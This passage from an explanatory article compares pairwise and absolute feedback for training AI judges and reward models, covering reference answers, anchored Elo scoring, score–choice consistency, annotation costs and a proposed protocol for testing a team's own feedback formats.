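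Training on pairs of answers that differ only in accuracy can also help a judge that will score single answers. In the Huawei study, adding such pairs raised the F1 score for detecting hallucinations, or invented facts, from 94.9 to 99.6. Ordinary preference pairs would probably help less, since their answers also differ in length and tone.

A wrong or outdated reference could lead a judge to penalise a correct answer. Shi and colleagues had people correct some of GPT-4o's references for the adversarial set. GPT-4.1's accuracy as a judge rose from 86.7% to 88.6% with the corrected references, so errors in references do lower accuracy slightly. But even references from much weaker models helped. Llama 3.1 70B was right 80.3% of the time without a reference and 83.4% with references from Tulu 2 7B. For questions that experts still dispute, a reference may teach the policy to agree with one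 side.

### Style and creative quality

Comparisons are the better default for judging style, which is hard to define in a rubric. People often find it easier to say which of two texts they prefer than to explain why a text deserves a 6. The painting experts also agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them.

But absolute feedback can also improve creative writing. Weng and colleagues trained four models using only scores for single answers, and all four improved on the Creative Writing v3 benchmark. Qwen3-4B rose from 59.4 to 79.8, and the others gained between 2.9 and 7.1 points. These results show that models can learn style without comparisons. The researchers didn't train matching models on comparisons, so it's unclear whether those would have done better or worse.

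References seem less useful for creative tasks, since a poem can be excellent without resembling the reference. Shi and colleagues found that references helped Qwen2.5-7B much less on creative tasks than on coding and maths, though Llama 3 8B still gained considerably on creative tasks.

If the goal is to satisfy users who will see only one answer, a developer should also check the results by having answers rated one at a time, because comparisons can exaggerate differences that users would never notice.

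### Order from comparisons, level from scores

Zhao and colleagues designed their painting study to combine the two formats. Agreement among the experts' rankings was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, as measured by Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. When the researchers split the experts into two groups at random, the groups' rankings correlated at 0.836 for comparisons and 0.757 for ratings.

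The experts always compared paintings after rating them, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement. Higher agreement also doesn't mean the rankings are more correct, since experts could share a bias.

Comparisons couldn't show whether the best landscape was as good as the best figure painting, because experts compared landscapes only with landscapes and figure paintings only with figure paintings. Ratings could, because all the experts used the same scale.

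To combine the two, the researchers first turned the comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A painting gains more points for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. The researchers then chose anchor paintings, up to two at each of the levels 2, 3 and 4, whose ratings the experts agreed on most. After each pass through the comparisons, they moved the anchors 15% of the way towards the positions that their ratings implied. Finally, they converted each Elo rating, q, to a score from 1 to 5:

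score = 1 + 4 × σ(a × q + b)

They fitted a and b to the anchors, so comparisons determined most of the order and the ratings that experts agreed on set the level.

With anchors, replacing Elo with a Bradley-Terry model that allows ties changed the scores by only 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without anchors. The choice of formula therefore matters little when anchors are used, but both formulas could still be wrong in the same way.

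A developer could do the same with AI answers by collecting comparisons between answers to the same prompt, plus absolute scores for a few answers that raters agree on. The scores would help establish how good the answers are in absolute terms, which those comparisons can't determine.

### Making a judge's scores and choices agree

Developers often want a judge that scores one answer at a time, which takes little compute, but still detects the fine differences that comparisons reveal. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, trained such a judge for images. They had it score two images separately, several times each, and rewarded it for scoring the preferred image higher.

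A Bradley-Terry reward caused a problem. It kept rising as the gap between the scores grew, even after the order was correct, so the judge pushed good images towards the top of the scale and worse ones towards the bottom. The researchers replaced it with a reward that stops at a margin, m:

reward for scoring the preferred image = 1 if its score − the other image's average score > m, otherwise 0

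If the margin is 1 and the other image's average score is 5, a score of 6.5 earns the full reward and a score of 9 earns no more. The judge therefore learns to rank the images without being rewarded for exaggerating the difference.

Another method changes the training data. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had an AI model both score and compare robot videos and answers about them. In 20.15% of pairs, the item that won the comparison had the lower score. They kept the comparisons and changed the scores as little as possible to fit them. Suppose the comparisons rank four items from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are in the wrong order, so both become 2.5, which rounds to 3, and the new scores are 1, 3, 3 and 5.

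This ensured that the training data contained no reversals. On new items, the trained model's scores and choices were consistent 71.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the best open model tested. That model had trained only on scores, so some of the improvement may come from adding comparisons rather than from removing reversals.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge, in the last stage, by having it assess the same answers in both formats and rewarding it more when the verdicts matched. On a benchmark built in the same way as the training data, the judge's consistency was 65.5%, up from 60.6% for the starting model. On a separate test, it agreed with people 76.8% of the time, compared with 74.5% without the last stage.

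A judge can be consistent and still biased, for example by favouring long answers in both formats. Editing scores to fit comparisons also copies any bias in the comparisons, so if a warm tone won some of them, the edited scores will reward warmth too. Editing the scores makes sense for style, where comparisons are the better guide, but not for safety, where the absolute labels should take priority.

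### What each format costs

Scoring each of G answers to a prompt once takes G judgements, while comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2. Judging each pair in both orders to reduce position bias doubles that number. Comparing one shared answer with each of the others, as Aggarwal and colleagues did, takes 2(G − 1) judgements when each pair is judged in both orders.

| Answers per prompt | Scores | Circle, as in *Nemotron 3 Nano* | One shared answer, both orders | All pairs, one order | All pairs, both orders |
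|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 30 | 120 | 240 |
| 64 | 64 | 64 | 126 | 2,016 | 4,032 |

Training time depends on how long each judgement takes as well as how many there are, and a prompt with two answers takes longer to process than a prompt with one. Liu and colleagues found that, with groups of eight, training against a judge that compares answers took about six times as long as training against one that scores them individually.

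Shi and colleagues compared every pair among five answers to each of 60,000 instructions, making 600,000 judgements. Writing one reference answer per instruction cost about $40 in total, so improving a judge with references can be much cheaper than running more comparisons.

Comparing each item with a few reference items can also make most comparisons unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to score paintings by having it compare 50 paintings with one another and each remaining painting with ten of those 50. This took about 31,000 comparisons instead of 4.5 million. The trained model's scores had a correlation of 0.709 with the experts' combined scores, compared with 0.557 for a model trained on its own direct ratings.

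For human annotators, the choice depends on how many comparisons the task requires. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that eight annotators worked faster and agreed more when comparing than when rating. But ranking many items takes many comparisons. The painting experts spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours rating.

A team with a fixed budget should consider hiring more raters before switching to comparisons. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours and produced a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the comparison ranking of all five experts. Three experts' ratings took about an hour and a half in total and correlated at 0.91 with the rating-based ranking of all five. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, because each uses its own format's ranking as the standard.

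### How a team could test its own feedback

A team can collect both pairwise and absolute feedback on a sample of its own answers and check whether the attribute weights differ, instead of relying on studies of other people's judges.

The team could start with several hundred prompts and two answers to each. The same judges should do three tasks in separate sessions, in random order: score the answers one at a time, score them side by side, and choose between them. This separates the effect of seeing the answers together from the effect of choosing rather than scoring. An AI judge would get a fresh prompt for each session.

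Next, the team needs to measure the qualities it cares about without using the judges' verdicts. A program can count words, experts can count factual errors, and a separate group can rate warmth. The team then fits the same formula to each format:

probability that A wins = σ( w₁ × extra words + w₂ × extra errors + w₃ × extra warmth )

"Extra" means A's amount minus B's. To use this formula with scores, the team converts each pair of scores into a win or a tie, counting a tie as half a win for each answer.

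The ratios between weights are more informative than the weights themselves, which can mislead because noisy or coarse judgements shrink all of them. Suppose 100 extra words add 0.4 in choices and 0.1 in separate scores, while one error subtracts 0.8 in both. Making up for an error then takes 200 extra words in choices and 800 in separate scores, so the choices give length four times as much weight relative to accuracy. This ratio becomes unstable if errors hardly affect the judgement, in which case the team should use another quality as the basis for comparison.

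Finally, the team needs a retest baseline. Some days later, judges repeat part of each task in the same format, and the team refits the formula. If the number of words that offset an error ranges from 200 to 900 between two rounds of scoring, a difference between 200 and 800 across formats is weak evidence that the format matters. If the number stays between 700 and 900 when judges score again, and near 200 when they choose again, the format is probably responsible. The team can estimate the margin of error by resampling its prompts many times and refitting the formula to each sample.

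Each rater needs to repeat many pairs. Zhao and colleagues had each expert repeat only 30, and with that number an agreement rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

The team should also include some pairs that differ in only one quality, because a weighted sum may be too simple and qualities such as length and completeness often occur together. If those pairs also show that length matters more in choices than in ratings, the team has good reason to believe it.

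If the formats differ by no more than the retest baseline, and the sample was large enough to detect a difference that matters, the team can choose the cheaper one. If they differ by more, the team should choose according to the purpose, then train a small model on feedback from each format to check whether the difference appears in the models' answers.
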